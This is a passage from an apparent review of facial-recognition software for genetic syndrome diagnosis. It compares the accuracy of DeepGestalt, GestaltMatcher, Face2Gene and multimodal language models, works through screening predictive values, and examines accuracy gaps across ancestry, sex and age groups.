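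For each comparison, FDNA trained a separate network with only two possible answers. It trained the Angelman network on 766 photographs of people with the syndrome and 2,699 of people with other syndromes. Neither experiment tested the program that doctors use, which chooses among hundreds of syndromes. The specialists were also at a disadvantage because they saw only a photograph. In a clinic, a doctor recognises Angelman syndrome at least as much by the child's movements, seizures and lack of speech as by the face.

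The remaining experiment, on the genes behind Noonan syndrome, did not directly compare DeepGestalt with specialists. In a 2010 study, two specialists looked at 81 photographs of patients with changes in one of four genes, and the study concluded that the face alone was not enough to identify the gene. DeepGestalt picked the right gene for most patients, but its test used different photographs and a choice of five genes.

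### GestaltMatcher in August 2026

Hustinx and colleagues report the latest results for the Bonn version of GestaltMatcher. Using one photograph at a time and the new ranking rule, it ranked the right disorder first for 47.0% of patients and in the top ten for 74.9% when its networks had trained on that disorder. When they had not, the figures were 23.1% and 44.4%. So for more than half of the patients whose disorder was absent from training, the top ten suggestions were all wrong, even though the gallery contained other people with the disorder.

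Among 156 patients with several photographs and disorders from the training set, the tool ranked the right disorder first 46.12% of the time when it used one randomly chosen photograph and the old rule. Pooling each patient's photographs and applying the new rule raised this to 60.94%. For disorders absent from training, the figure rose from 18.54% to 26.71%.

Pooling the photographs was enough by itself to reach 56.04% for the trained disorders. For the others, it left top-1 accuracy unchanged but raised top-5 accuracy from 27.62% to 32.10%. The researchers also tested having someone who knew the diagnosis pick each patient's best photograph, which on average was more accurate than pooling. Doctors can't choose photographs that way, but the result suggests that the list of suggested disorders depends heavily on which photograph they upload.

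### Why the scores are not comparable

DeepGestalt's score of 60.0% and GestaltMatcher's 60.94% can't show which program is better, because the two tests had no patients or scoring method in common. DeepGestalt was tested on FDNA's own cases, with 216 possible answers and every photograph counted equally. GestaltMatcher was tested using several photographs of each patient, with 710 possible answers and every disorder counted equally.

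Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin made a fairer comparison in *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*. They ran DeepGestalt and FDNA's version of GestaltMatcher on the same 4,796 photographs, 323 of which showed unaffected people. The table shows their results alongside the others, all for one photograph at a time.

| Program and test | Syndromes tested | Syndromes the program can suggest | Top-1 | Top-10 |
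|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGestalt, FDNA's test | 92 | 216 | 60% | 91% |
| DeepGestalt, Berlin, smaller set | 17 | at least 340 | 58% | 91% |
| DeepGestalt, Berlin, all patients | 110 | at least 340 | 56% | 79% |
| FDNA's GestaltMatcher, Berlin, all patients | 103 | at least 1,128 | 43% | 67% |
| Bonn's GestaltMatcher, trained disorders | 349 | 710 | 47% | 75% |
| Bonn's GestaltMatcher, other disorders | 361 | 710 | 23% | 44% |

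The same version of DeepGestalt had a top-10 accuracy of 91% on the 17 syndromes and 79% on the 110, so the difference between the two rows comes from the patients. Accuracy also varied widely between syndromes. For seven of them, DeepGestalt always ranked the correct diagnosis first. Its top-1 accuracy across all 110 averaged 56%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular syndrome.

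DeepGestalt beat GestaltMatcher in Berlin partly because it had fewer wrong answers to choose from. The researchers also scored each program only on syndromes it could suggest, so DeepGestalt's inability to name the others didn't lower its score. DeepGestalt would probably be more useful to a doctor who strongly suspects a fairly common syndrome, and GestaltMatcher to one who has run out of ideas.

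Small studies often select their patients even more tightly. *First Italian experience using the automated craniofacial gestalt analysis* reports on 19 children from a hospital in Rome. Each had a molecularly confirmed diagnosis, a good photograph and a syndrome for which Face2Gene had a validated model. The task is easier still in studies of a single distinctive syndrome. The review *AI-assisted facial analysis in healthcare* (Lei, Dang and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which Face2Gene ranked Cornelia de Lange syndrome first for 83.7% of patients. A high score in either kind of study is no reason to expect similar accuracy in a general clinic.

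### Telling affected people from unaffected people

All the tests so far used people who had a syndrome, but a paediatrician often needs to know whether a child has one at all. DeepGestalt can't return "none" as a result, but its scores might still be lower for unaffected people. Pantel, Hajjir and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*, tested this with photographs of 323 patients, 19 for each of 17 syndromes, and of 323 unaffected people of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

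The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate patients from unaffected people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected person, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. DeepGestalt's highest score for each face gave an AUROC of 0.72. These scores averaged 0.47 for patients and 0.27 for unaffected people, but one unaffected person scored 0.85.

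Fragile X syndrome was among the 30 suggestions for 82% of the unaffected people, and 17 syndromes each appeared on more than half of their lists. In the later Berlin study, both DeepGestalt and GestaltMatcher suggested Angelman syndrome for more than 80% of unaffected people, and for 72% of patients who had a different syndrome. Finding Angelman syndrome on the list is therefore almost no evidence that a child has it. Treacher Collins syndrome rarely appeared on the lists of unaffected people, so finding it there is stronger evidence.

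Pantel and colleagues used this pattern to build a second program, which uses all 30 scores to classify a face as more like a patient's or an unaffected person's. This raised the AUROC to 0.89. The program correctly classified 75.5% of the patients (its sensitivity) and 86.4% of the unaffected people (its specificity). It identified everyone with Apert, Wolf-Hirschhorn or Williams syndrome but only 7 of the 19 people with Klinefelter syndrome, which often leaves the face looking ordinary.

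FDNA's D-Score does the same job with a network trained on more data. In the 2024 Berlin study it reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for DeepGestalt's top score and 0.55 for GestaltMatcher's. GestaltMatcher's top scores were about as high for unaffected people as for patients, which makes sense because almost any face has a near neighbour in a large gallery.

These tests probably overstate how well the programs would do in a clinic. Physicians had screened the photographs of unaffected people and kept only those without facial features that suggested a syndrome. This excluded healthy children with unusual faces, whom a screening program is most likely to flag by mistake. The 2024 study used the same 323 photographs of unaffected people as the earlier study, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier results.

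Three-dimensional cameras capture more of the face's shape, but software that uses them still makes many mistakes. *Automated syndrome diagnosis by three-dimensional facial imaging* (2020) describes a test on 7,057 people, including 3,327 patients with 396 syndromes. The software correctly classified 96% of unaffected people who were not related to a patient, but on average it recognised only 49% of the people with each syndrome. That average rose to 56.9% when unaffected people were left out of the analysis, so including "no syndrome" as a possible answer made diagnosis harder. The software also often classified patients' unaffected relatives as having a syndrome, frequently the one in their own family. The paper suggests that some of these relatives may have mild, unrecognised disease, but ordinary family resemblance could also explain the result.

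### What a positive screening result means

Suppose a program flags a child as likely to have a genetic syndrome. The parents will want to know how likely it is that the program is right. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the program's sensitivity and specificity and on how common syndromes are among the children tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

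A screening tool from Children's National Hospital in Washington provides realistic numbers. Porras and colleagues published it in 2021, and Lei and colleagues list its sensitivity as 90%, its specificity as 86% and its accuracy as 88%. The researchers used photographs of 1,400 children with 128 genetic conditions and 1,400 matched children without one. If 10,000 children take such a test, the results depend on where the children come from:

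| Share of children with a syndrome | Affected and flagged | Affected and missed | Unaffected and flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 1,386 | 6% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 1,260 | 42% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 700 | 87% |

At a prevalence of 1%, which is plausible for screening children in general, 94 of every 100 children the tool flags do not have a syndrome. Among 10,000 children, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 who are affected and wrongly flag about 1,386 of the 9,900 who are not. In a referral clinic where half the children have a syndrome, about 87% of those flagged would have one. The published accuracy of 88% applies to a group like the one in the referral clinic, since half of the children in the study were affected.

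A negative result lowers the chance of a syndrome from 1% to about 0.1% in general screening, and from 50% to about 10% in the referral clinic. A 10% chance is too high for a doctor to stop investigating. The 87% is probably an overestimate as well, because healthy children referred to a geneticist are more likely than others to have unusual faces.

Children's National Hospital's *Machine learning tool detects the risk of genetic syndromes in children* describes general screening in paediatricians' offices and maternity wards. Its senior researcher, Marius George Linguraru, also hopes for newborn screening. He notes that about 140 million babies are born each year, and eight million of them have a serious birth defect of at least partly genetic origin. If all newborns were screened, a specificity of 86% would mean false alarms for about 18 million of the other 132 million. The tool would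 also miss many of the eight million, because their defects don't show in the face.

Screening can be worthwhile despite many false alarms if the follow-up is cheap and harmless, but genetic evaluation is neither quick nor cheap. The CdLS Foundation's *Artificial intelligence detects risk of genetic syndromes in children* quotes the tool's developers, who worry that cautious clinicians may send healthy children with an atypical appearance for expensive, unnecessary evaluations. For half of the alarms to be right at a prevalence of 1%, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.1% at the same sensitivity.

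The developers also compare their 88% with the 64% accuracy of trained paediatricians in recognising Down syndrome by physical examination. The paediatricians saw different children and had a different task, so the comparison isn't informative. A better test would have paediatricians and the tool assess the same children before anyone knew the diagnosis.

*Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* describes a tool doctors can already use, the "Pediatrician View" in Face2Gene, which shows the D-Score to help them decide whether to refer a child. The predictive value of a high D-Score in an ordinary paediatric practice depends on the chosen cut-off and on how common genetic syndromes are among the children seen there. The Berlin study set no cut-off, and its sample can't be used to estimate that prevalence.

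### General-purpose language models

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can also suggest a syndrome from a face. *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B on photographs from GMDB. Each model had to give 50 ranked diagnoses for each photograph. The correct diagnosis was among the 50 for 14 to 18% of photographs of diseases with at least six images in the database, and for 0.6 to 1.4% of photographs of rarer ones. GestaltMatcher does far better with only ten suggestions, though it trains on this database and considers only the disorders in it.

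The researchers compared the models with a list of 50 diseases drawn at random. The random list contained the right diagnosis for 12.0% of photographs of the better-represented diseases and 8.2% of photographs of the rarer ones. The models did slightly better than the list on the better-represented diseases and much worse on the rarer ones.

Scoring "worse than random" is less damning than it sounds. The researchers drew the random list from the 581 diseases that occurred in the test, while the models could name any of the thousands of known genetic diseases. They also drew the list only once, so its scores depend on which 50 diseases it happened to contain. The 3,864 queries about rarer diseases must include many repeated photographs, because 306 diseases with fewer than six images each can supply at most 1,530 images.

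Researchers found stronger evidence against the models when they swapped each patient's photograph for another patient's. If a model's diagnoses depended on the face, its accuracy should have dropped sharply. For the better-represented diseases, it fell by only 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. The models repeatedly suggested a few well-known syndromes. Five diseases made up 72 to 93% of their first suggestions, whereas the five most common true diagnoses accounted for 17% of the photographs. Gemma mostly suggested Williams or Cornelia de Lange syndrome.

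Attempts to direct the models' attention did little to improve their accuracy. The main method was to draw red circles around facial features that might be abnormal. When a physician drew the circles on 100 photographs, each model found the right diagnosis for 8 of them, about the same as with circles from an image-editing program. Describing the face in words and diagnosing from the description raised Gemma's accuracy from 15.9% to 18.3%. The models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right, so a doctor couldn't have used it to filter out the wrong lists.

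The three models have between 27 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and can run on a hospital's own computer. Song and colleagues chose this setup partly to protect patients' privacy. They also switched off the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The results are a good reason not to use these models in this way, but they don't show how larger commercial models, or even these three with thinking switched on, would perform.

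### Face scores as evidence about a variant

After a laboratory sequences a patient's genes, it has to decide whether a suspicious variant causes disease. Most laboratories follow rules from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, which combine different kinds of evidence. One criterion, PP4, applies when the patient's features closely fit a disease with a single genetic cause. It normally counts as "supporting" evidence, the weakest of four grades, followed by "moderate", "strong" and "very strong".

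Hsieh, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Next-Generation Phenotyping in Dysmorphology to Support Variant Interpretation in Mowat-Wilson Syndrome*, used GestaltMatcher to grade this evidence and calculated how high the face score had to be for each grade. Their patient was a four-year-old with suspected Mowat-Wilson syndrome and a variant that neither parent carried. GestaltMatcher ranked Mowat-Wilson syndrome first. Three of the child's four photographs reached the moderate grade, and the fourth only supporting.

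That difference can matter. In a widely used Bayesian version of the rules, a laboratory starts with a 10% probability that a variant causes disease, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Strong evidence multiplies them by 18.7, moderate evidence by 4.3 and supporting evidence by 2.1. Suppose a variant already has one piece of strong evidence:

- with a photograph that reaches the moderate grade, the odds are 1/9 × 18.7 × 4.3 ≈ 9, a probability of 90%
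- with a photograph that reaches only the supporting grade, the odds are 1/9 × 18.7 × 2.1 ≈ 4.3, a probability of 81%

The usual threshold for calling a variant "likely pathogenic" is 90%, so the choice of photograph could determine whether the family gets a diagnosis or an uncertain result. A laboratory that uses face scores needs to set a rule for choosing or combining photographs before it sees the scores.

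Multiplying also assumes that each piece of evidence is new. If a geneticist has already counted the child's facial features towards PP4, a high score for the same face adds little information. The study gives only limited reassurance on this point because it analysed one undiagnosed child, with an infant with a confirmed diagnosis as a further example, and the supporting PEDIA analysis used simulated exome data. Mowat-Wilson syndrome is also a favourable case because its facial features are distinctive, but in the 2019 test on published photographs, DeepGestalt ranked it first for several patients and 58th for another.

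### Evidence from the clinic

To learn whether the software helps, researchers would need to recruit patients before their diagnosis is known and give the software's suggestions to only some of the doctors. They could then compare how many patients in each group get a diagnosis, how long it takes and how many unnecessary tests follow. Wenderott and colleagues searched the literature on Face2Gene up to May 2024 and found 40 studies, of which only two were prospective. Most of the others looked back at patients with known diagnoses or described a few cases.

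The review found only one earlier study that had asked clinicians about their experience with Face2Gene. It was *The point-of-care use of a facial phenotyping tool in the genetics clinic* (2021), in which a genetics clinic with a diverse group of patients made the app part of its appointments. Ten clinicians surveyed a year later found the app easy to use but had doubts about its usefulness, patients' consent and data security.

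Wenderott and colleagues interviewed 15 clinicians in German university hospitals. Ten used the Face2Gene app routinely, three used it occasionally and two had stopped using it. Nine said they used it before genetic testing to form a first impression, and some used it during or after testing to help interpret the results. Twelve reported good experiences. The interviews do not show whether the app led to better or faster diagnoses. Most of the interviewees were regular users, and several of the researchers work at the Bonn institutes that develop GestaltMatcher.

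When asked about AI in their field generally, eight of the 15 interviewees named overtrust as a risk. Face2Gene gives some grounds for this worry because it returns a full list of syndromes for every face, including a healthy child's. A doctor who reads "fragile X syndrome" may start to notice a long face and large ears that would otherwise have seemed normal. One interviewee considered the app most useful to doctors early in their careers, but they are probably also the least able to recognise a bad list.

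Genetic testing is the main protection against a wrong list. "We would never make a diagnosis based on this alone without molecular correlation," one clinician said. A test that covers many genes can show that the software was wrong, but a test of only the suggested gene may come back negative and miss the real cause. Testing also protects less if the laboratory counts the face score as PP4 evidence, because a misleading resemblance could then both prompt the test and help turn an uncertain variant into a diagnosis.

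## How accuracy differs between groups of patients

A program can work well for one group of patients and badly for another, and its average accuracy won't show the difference. GMDB records ancestry, sex and age for many of its patients, so researchers can use it to look for these differences. Results from GMDB are easy to misread, though, and some are based on very small samples.

### Who is in the database

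*GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection that, in April 2024, held 10,980 facial photographs of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders. The ancestry of 16% of the patients is unknown. Of the rest, 67% are European, 19% Asian, 7% African and 7% "Others", a group that includes Latin Americans. According to the paper, however, 90% of the world's births take place outside Europe.

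The 7% comes to about 490 African patients, fewer than one per disorder. Medical journals publish few photographs of such patients. More than 40% of the African patients, and over 80% of those of sub-Saharan ancestry, had never appeared in a publication before clinicians contributed their photographs to the database.

Ancestry is based on what patients report about their families. Someone born in Germany whose grandparents all came from there counts as European, and someone with a Gambian father and an Eastern European mother counts as mixed. The mix of ancestries is fairly balanced for some disorders, such as Williams syndrome and Cohen syndrome, but not for all, so two ancestry groups in a test can have quite different disorders.

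### Why African patients appear to do better

Lesmann and colleagues tested GestaltMatcher, which was trained mostly on photographs of Europeans, on 882 photographs that it had not trained on, covering 275 disorders. For the six disorders with test photographs of both African and European patients, it ranked the right disorder first more often for the Europeans, by 16.96 percentage points. Across all disorders, it ranked the right one first for 62.07% of the photographs of African patients and 55.45% of those of European patients, but the two groups' photographs covered different sets of disorders.

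| Group | Top-1, whole test set (photographs) | Disorders shared with Europeans | Group's top-1 on shared disorders (photographs) | Europeans' top-1 on the same disorders (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 62.07% (29) | 6 | 64.29% (14) | 81.25% (32) |
| Asian | 53.54% (127) | 36 | 57.83% (83) | 64.75% (139) |
| Others | 73.91% (69) | 20 | 81.13% (53) | 69.56% (115) |
| European | 55.45% (523) | – | – | – |

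The result reverses because the European photographs cover many more disorders, including ultra-rare ones that are hard for the software. It was right for 26 of the 32 European photographs (81%) showing the six shared disorders, but for 264 of the 491 (54%) showing other disorders. Those 491 photographs determine most of the European score, and the African patients had few of the same disorders.

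The African scores are also very imprecise. The 62.07% represents 18 correct answers out of 29. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* photographs,

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

which here is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 29), or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction. The Wilson method, a version that works better for small samples, gives 44% to 77%. The European interval, 51% to 60%, lies entirely inside it. Both calculations treat every photograph as a different patient, so any repeated patients would make the true uncertainty larger.

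The fairer comparison on six disorders uses even fewer photographs. GestaltMatcher was right for 9 of 14 photographs of African patients, and two more correct answers would have nearly closed the gap with European patients. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 44 percentage points higher accuracy for European patients to 9 points higher for African patients. Researchers would need about 110 photographs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 17 points.

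Restricting the test to shared disorders doesn't make the groups fully comparable, either. The percentages pool all the photographs, so if most of the European patients had the easiest of the six disorders to identify and most of the African patients had the hardest, accuracy would be higher for the Europeans even if the software identified each disorder equally well in both groups. Calculating accuracy separately for each disorder would remove this problem, but 14 photographs for six disorders are too few to give reliable figures.

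On shared disorders, accuracy was 6.92 points lower for Asian patients than for European patients, with a confidence interval from 20 points lower to 6 points higher. Lesmann and colleagues note that earlier studies, including some from Japan and India, suggest that software trained on Europeans works better for Asian than for African patients. The gaps for Asian and African patients in GMDB fit that pattern, although they come from different sets of disorders.

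For shared disorders, accuracy was about 12 points higher in the "Others" group than in Europeans. Lesmann and colleagues suggest that the group's Latin American patients may look fairly similar to Europeans. That could explain equal accuracy but not higher accuracy, which seems more likely to be due to chance or a different mix of the 20 disorders.

### Sex and age

GestaltMatcher did about equally well for male patients (55.37% top-1 accuracy) and female patients (55.98%), but scored 67.14% on photographs with no recorded sex. Leaving sex unrecorded can't itself make a face easier to recognise, so the gap shows how much accuracy can vary between groups for reasons unrelated to the label.

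Top-1 accuracy was lowest for infants under one year, at 52.83%, and highest for patients aged ten and over, at 58.18%. However, only 53 photographs were of infants, and three more correct answers would have given infants the highest accuracy. The first ten suggestions included the right disorder most often for children aged five to nine (86.09%), and more often for infants (79.25%) than for patients aged ten and over (77.58%). Age was unknown for 412 of the 882 photographs.

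These results are only weak evidence that the software is less accurate for babies. Lower accuracy is still plausible, because some of the facial features that distinguish a syndrome develop only after infancy.

### Missed diagnoses and false alarms

Every patient in the GMDB test had a diagnosis, so the scores measure how often the software finds a disorder that is present. A lower score for one group means more missed diagnoses in that group. The scores can't show whether the software also raises more false alarms among healthy children of some ancestries.

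In research on algorithmic fairness, "equal opportunity" requires the same sensitivity in every group, so that affected people are equally likely to be identified whichever group they belong to. "Equalised odds" also requires the same specificity, which makes the rate of false positives equal across groups. Lesmann and colleagues compare top-k accuracy between groups of patients, which comes close to testing equal opportunity.

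Missing a syndrome can delay a child's diagnosis and care, while a false alarm can put a healthy child through unnecessary tests and worry the parents.

The number of children affected by each type of error depends on where doctors use the software. Suppose its sensitivity is 17 percentage points lower and its specificity 10 points lower for one ancestry group than for another. In general screening of 10,000 children from the group with lower accuracy, 1% of whom have a syndrome, the software would miss 17 more affected children and flag 990 more healthy ones. Among 10,000 children from the same group at referral clinics, half of whom have a syndrome, it would miss 850 more affected children and flag 500 more healthy ones. A study that measures only sensitivity would overlook most of the additional errors in general screening.

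### Down syndrome in Congolese and Flemish children

An early test of Face2Gene found one of the clearest gaps. In *Facial dysmorphism is influenced by ethnic background of the patient* (2015), Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues gave the program photographs of 19 Congolese and 20 Flemish children with Down syndrome, who were similar in age and sex. The program listed Down syndrome among its first ten suggestions for 16 of the Flemish children (80%) but only 7 of the Congolese children (37%). On average, it ranked the syndrome 7th for the Flemish children and 23rd for the Congolese children.

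This study is also small, but the gap is so wide (95% confidence interval about 12 to 64 points) that chance is unlikely to explain it. All the children had the same syndrome, so differences in the mix of disorders can't explain it. However, none of them were newborns, and doctors most need to recognise Down syndrome at that age.

Lumaka and colleagues also tested 54 African patients with intellectual disability who did not have Down syndrome. The program did not put Down syndrome in the top ten for any of them. The researchers had no Flemish patients without the syndrome, so they could compare missed diagnoses between the two populations but not false alarms.

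After the program was retrained on African patients, it listed Down syndrome among its top ten suggestions for 18 of the 19 Congolese children who had it, but also for 46 of the 54 African patients who did not. The paper's abstract reports only the first result. Judged by equal opportunity alone, the retrained program would look like a success despite the 46 false alarms. FDNA has changed Face2Gene a great deal since 2015, so neither version's results show how well the current one works.

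### Studies of one or two syndromes in many countries

At about the same time, a team led by the US National Human Genome Research Institute began comparing syndromes across populations. For *Down syndrome in diverse populations* (2017), the team collected photographs and clinical information on 65 people from 13 countries. *Down syndrome indicators in diverse populations*, from the hospital Children's National, describes the study as the first such comparison for Down syndrome. The hospital's software identified the facial features most characteristic of the syndrome in each population, and the study found that physical features varied between populations. The study included an average of five people per country, so it could compare only broad groups.

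The team later studied 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, in which a small piece of chromosome 22 is missing. According to *Review on Facial-Recognition-Based Applications in Disease Diagnosis*, the team's program had a sensitivity and a specificity above 96.6% in all four groups tested: Caucasians, Africans, Asians and Latin Americans. The program therefore did well on equalised odds, which compares both figures across groups.

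Researchers at Children's National also trained software to distinguish Noonan syndrome from Williams (or Williams–Beuren) syndrome. *Objective differential diagnosis of Noonan and Williams–Beuren syndromes in diverse populations* reports that a single model for all patients was right 85.68% of the time. Separate models for each population were right for 93.65% of African, 91.30% of Caucasian, 89.17% of Latin American and 87.88% of Asian patients. In every population, the eyes were further apart in Noonan syndrome and the mouth was wider in Williams syndrome, but a few subtler differences were specific to one population.

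This study measured accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake together. Each mistake confuses one syndrome with the other, so the results don't cover healthy children. The 85.68% figure is for all patients together, so it doesn't show which group the single model was least accurate for.

In both the 22q11.2 and the Noonan–Williams studies, the programs were about as accurate for African patients as for the others, or more accurate. Their task was easier than that of Face2Gene or GestaltMatcher because each chose between only two answers, and their developers trained them on patients from all the populations tested. The studies show that software can recognise these syndromes in people of African descent, but a program that ranks hundreds of disorders has far fewer examples of each to learn from.

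### Newer tests in Colombia and Singapore

Echeverry-Quiceno, Candelo and colleagues (2023), in *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases*, tested Face2Gene on 51 patients in Cali, Colombia, where most people have mixed ancestry and the Indigenous American and African contributions outweigh the European one. The program ranked the right syndrome first for all 19 patients with Down syndrome, 6 of the 9 with Noonan syndrome, 1 of the 12 with neurofibromatosis type 1 and none of the 11 with Morquio syndrome.

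The low scores for the last two syndromes are not evidence of an ancestry gap, because the researchers found no photographs of European patients with either syndrome to compare. They also measured the patients' faces and found that neurofibromatosis changed them no more than expected from chance differences between healthy people. For Morquio syndrome, the program's first five suggestions always included a disorder from the same family, so it usually recognised the type of face without identifying the exact disease.

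Noonan syndrome is the more informative case, because Face2Gene ranked it first for all 24 European patients in the comparison. It did so for 6 of the 9 Colombian patients. Echeverry-Quiceno and colleagues describe the difference as not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09), but Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a *P* value of about 0.015, which would normally count as significant. However, the European photographs came from public sources, while the researchers recruited the Colombian patients from a hospital. Public photographs tend to show typical cases, and some may have been in Face2Gene's training data. Either could have widened the gap.

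Face2Gene had a perfect score for Down syndrome, but how closely the faces matched its model of the syndrome varied more among the Colombians. Their matches ranged from very low to very high, while the Europeans' ranged from medium to very high. The average didn't differ significantly, but some of the Colombian patients were evidently poor matches. Down syndrome still came first for them, perhaps because it is so distinctive that no other syndrome fitted better. A rarer syndrome with a similarly weak match might drop down the list.

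The study also photographed 79 unaffected Colombians, but used their photos only to measure how each syndrome changes the face. It didn't report how often Face2Gene would have suggested a syndrome for them, so it tested only for missed diagnoses.

*Fostering equity in precision health through diverse 3D facial data* (Jamuar, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from Singapore on false alarms by Cliniface, a free program that takes 58 measurements from a three-dimensional photograph and reports any outside the usual range as dysmorphic features. The program's ranges came from people of European descent. The researchers measured 879 people of Chinese ancestry, most of them children, and calculated new ranges.

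They then applied both sets of ranges to eight other people of Chinese ancestry. Cliniface reported a median of 5.5 dysmorphic features per person with the European ranges and one with the Chinese ranges. The Chinese participants had wider faces than Europeans at every age, and shorter eye openings. A child with ordinary features for a Chinese family could therefore look abnormal by a European standard.

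The Chinese ranges also reduced the number of reported features for two Malay people and one Filipino. The number stayed at three for one Indian person and rose from five to six for one Pakistani person. One or two people can't represent a population, but the results illustrate that the label "Asian" may be of little help in choosing a suitable reference for a patient. Reporting fewer features is an improvement only if the program still detects the real ones, and checking that would require a test on patients with known syndromes.

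Goel and colleagues recommend that developers report performance separately by ancestry and test their tools on new patients from diverse populations. To measure false alarms, developers would also have to test healthy children from each population.

### Clinicians make errors across ancestries too

Patients at clinics without the software depend on a clinician's ability to recognise an unusual face. Most textbook descriptions of syndromes are of European patients, which can mislead doctors as well as programs.

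The facial signs of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, for example, vary between populations. *Ontogeny of the facial phenotypic variability in Mexican patients* summarises studies in which African and African American patients had only subtle facial signs, with unusual ears more common than other features. Researchers have described Chinese and Chilean patients as similar to Caucasian ones, while the long face often seen in the syndrome was not typical of Japanese patients. *Consequences of 22q11.2 Microdeletion on the Genome, Individual and Population Levels* describes the syndrome as underdiagnosed and particularly hard to recognise in people of African descent. It also reports that about 75% of patients are diagnosed because of a heart defect. A child without a heart defect depends more on a doctor noticing other signs, so a doctor who knows the syndrome only from European faces is probably more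 likely to miss the diagnosis.

Lumaka and colleagues showed photographs of 127 Congolese patients with intellectual disability to ten experienced clinicians, five working in Africa and five in Europe. Each clinician rated every face as normal, uncertain or clearly dysmorphic. The European clinicians chose "normal" in 47% of their ratings and the African clinicians in 29%. The kappa statistic for agreement between the two groups was 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

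The paper concludes that the European clinicians were less able to recognise dysmorphic features in African patients, and Lesmann and colleagues repeat this conclusion. The evidence for it is indirect, because no one knew the correct rating for each face, so a rating of "normal" was not necessarily a mistake. The closest thing to an independent standard was a count of minor facial anomalies that two of the researchers had made when they examined the patients. Both groups' ratings correlated with this count about equally well (0.41 for the African clinicians and 0.42 for the Europeans).

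This pattern suggests that the groups ranked the faces in much the same way but set different thresholds for calling a face dysmorphic. European clinicians will miss African children with a syndrome if their threshold is too high, and African clinicians will refer healthy children if theirs is too low. The groups' ratings overlapped, as the European who gave the highest ratings overall scored the faces as more dysmorphic than two of the five Africans did. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with European patients, so the African clinicians may have been readier to call any face dysmorphic.

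The study can't show whether Face2Gene or a clinician is fairer to Congolese children, because the software had to name a syndrome while the clinicians only had to say whether a face looked unusual.

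## Why accuracy differs and what narrows the gap

In 2015, Face2Gene recognised Down syndrome less often in Congolese children than in Flemish ones. A gap like this has three plausible causes. The program may have learned from too few African patients. Healthy faces may differ between the two populations, so that the program mistakes an ordinary feature for a sign of disease or overlooks a real sign. Or the syndrome itself may change the face differently in the two populations.

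A shortage of African patients in the training data matters only if faces differ between populations. If Congolese and Flemish children looked alike both with and without the syndrome, the network could learn equally well about both groups from photographs of Flemish patients. The kind of difference determines what developers need to collect. To correct for differences between healthy faces, they need photographs of healthy people, who are easy to find. If a syndrome looks different in each population, they need photographs of patients with that syndrome from each one.

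### Training on patients from more populations

Lesmann and colleagues tested whether the ancestry of the training patients matters when their number stays the same. They trained GestaltMatcher on about 3,140 photographs of European patients plus about 1,570 more, either all of European patients or all of non-European patients. They kept the mix of disorders the same, repeated the experiment with five random draws, and tested the networks on other patients from 13 ancestry groups.

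Averaged over the groups, top-1 accuracy was 49.65% with the European training set and 66.90% with the mixed one. Top-5 accuracy was 69.95% and 81.24% according to the paper's text. The 69.95% is probably a misprint, because the table gives 67.95%, which is also the average of the 13 groups. The top-5 gain would then be 13.29 percentage points, not the 11.29 in the abstract.

| Ancestry group | Its photographs in the mixed training set | Test photographs | Top-1, European training | Top-1, mixed training |
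|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 3,139 | 445 | 56.2% | 52.4% |
| East Asian | 283 | 31 | 37.8% | 55.8% |
| Latin American/Hispanic | 258 | 28 | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Middle Eastern/West Asian | 211 | 30 | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| South Asian | 200 | 19 | 53.7% | 72.2% |
| Sub-Saharan African | 119 | 18 | 28.9% | 54.2% |
| Native American | 63 | 15 | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| South-East Asian | 51 | 5 | 24.4% | 72.1% |

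The headline averages weight every group equally, although some groups had only four to six test photographs. If every photograph counts equally, top-1 accuracy rises only from about 54% to 56%, because 70% of the photographs show Europeans. For photographs of non-Europeans alone, it rises from about 48% to 64%, which is probably the fairest summary of the benefit because it doesn't depend on tiny groups.

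The paper is inconsistent about the effect on Europeans. According to the abstract, accuracy for Europeans did not decrease, but in the results section it fell by 3.82 points for top-1 and 3.61 points for top-5. The mixed training set contained a third fewer European photographs, which may well explain the drop. A developer who adds patients to an existing collection doesn't have to remove any European photographs, so this loss may not occur in practice. Training a third set of networks on the 3,140 European photographs alone would have shown whether the added patients raised or lowered accuracy for Europeans.

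Some of the improvement may come from the network using ancestry to guess the disorder. In GMDB, the mix of disorders varies by ancestry group. If most South-East Asian patients in the training set had one of three disorders, the network could learn to favour those three for any South-East Asian face. This would raise its score on test patients from the same database but wouldn't help a clinic in Bangkok that sees other disorders.

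Even so, the experiment is good evidence that adding more European patients is a poor substitute for adding patients from elsewhere. It can't show whether the faces differ because of the syndromes or would differ without them.

### Adding patients to the gallery alone

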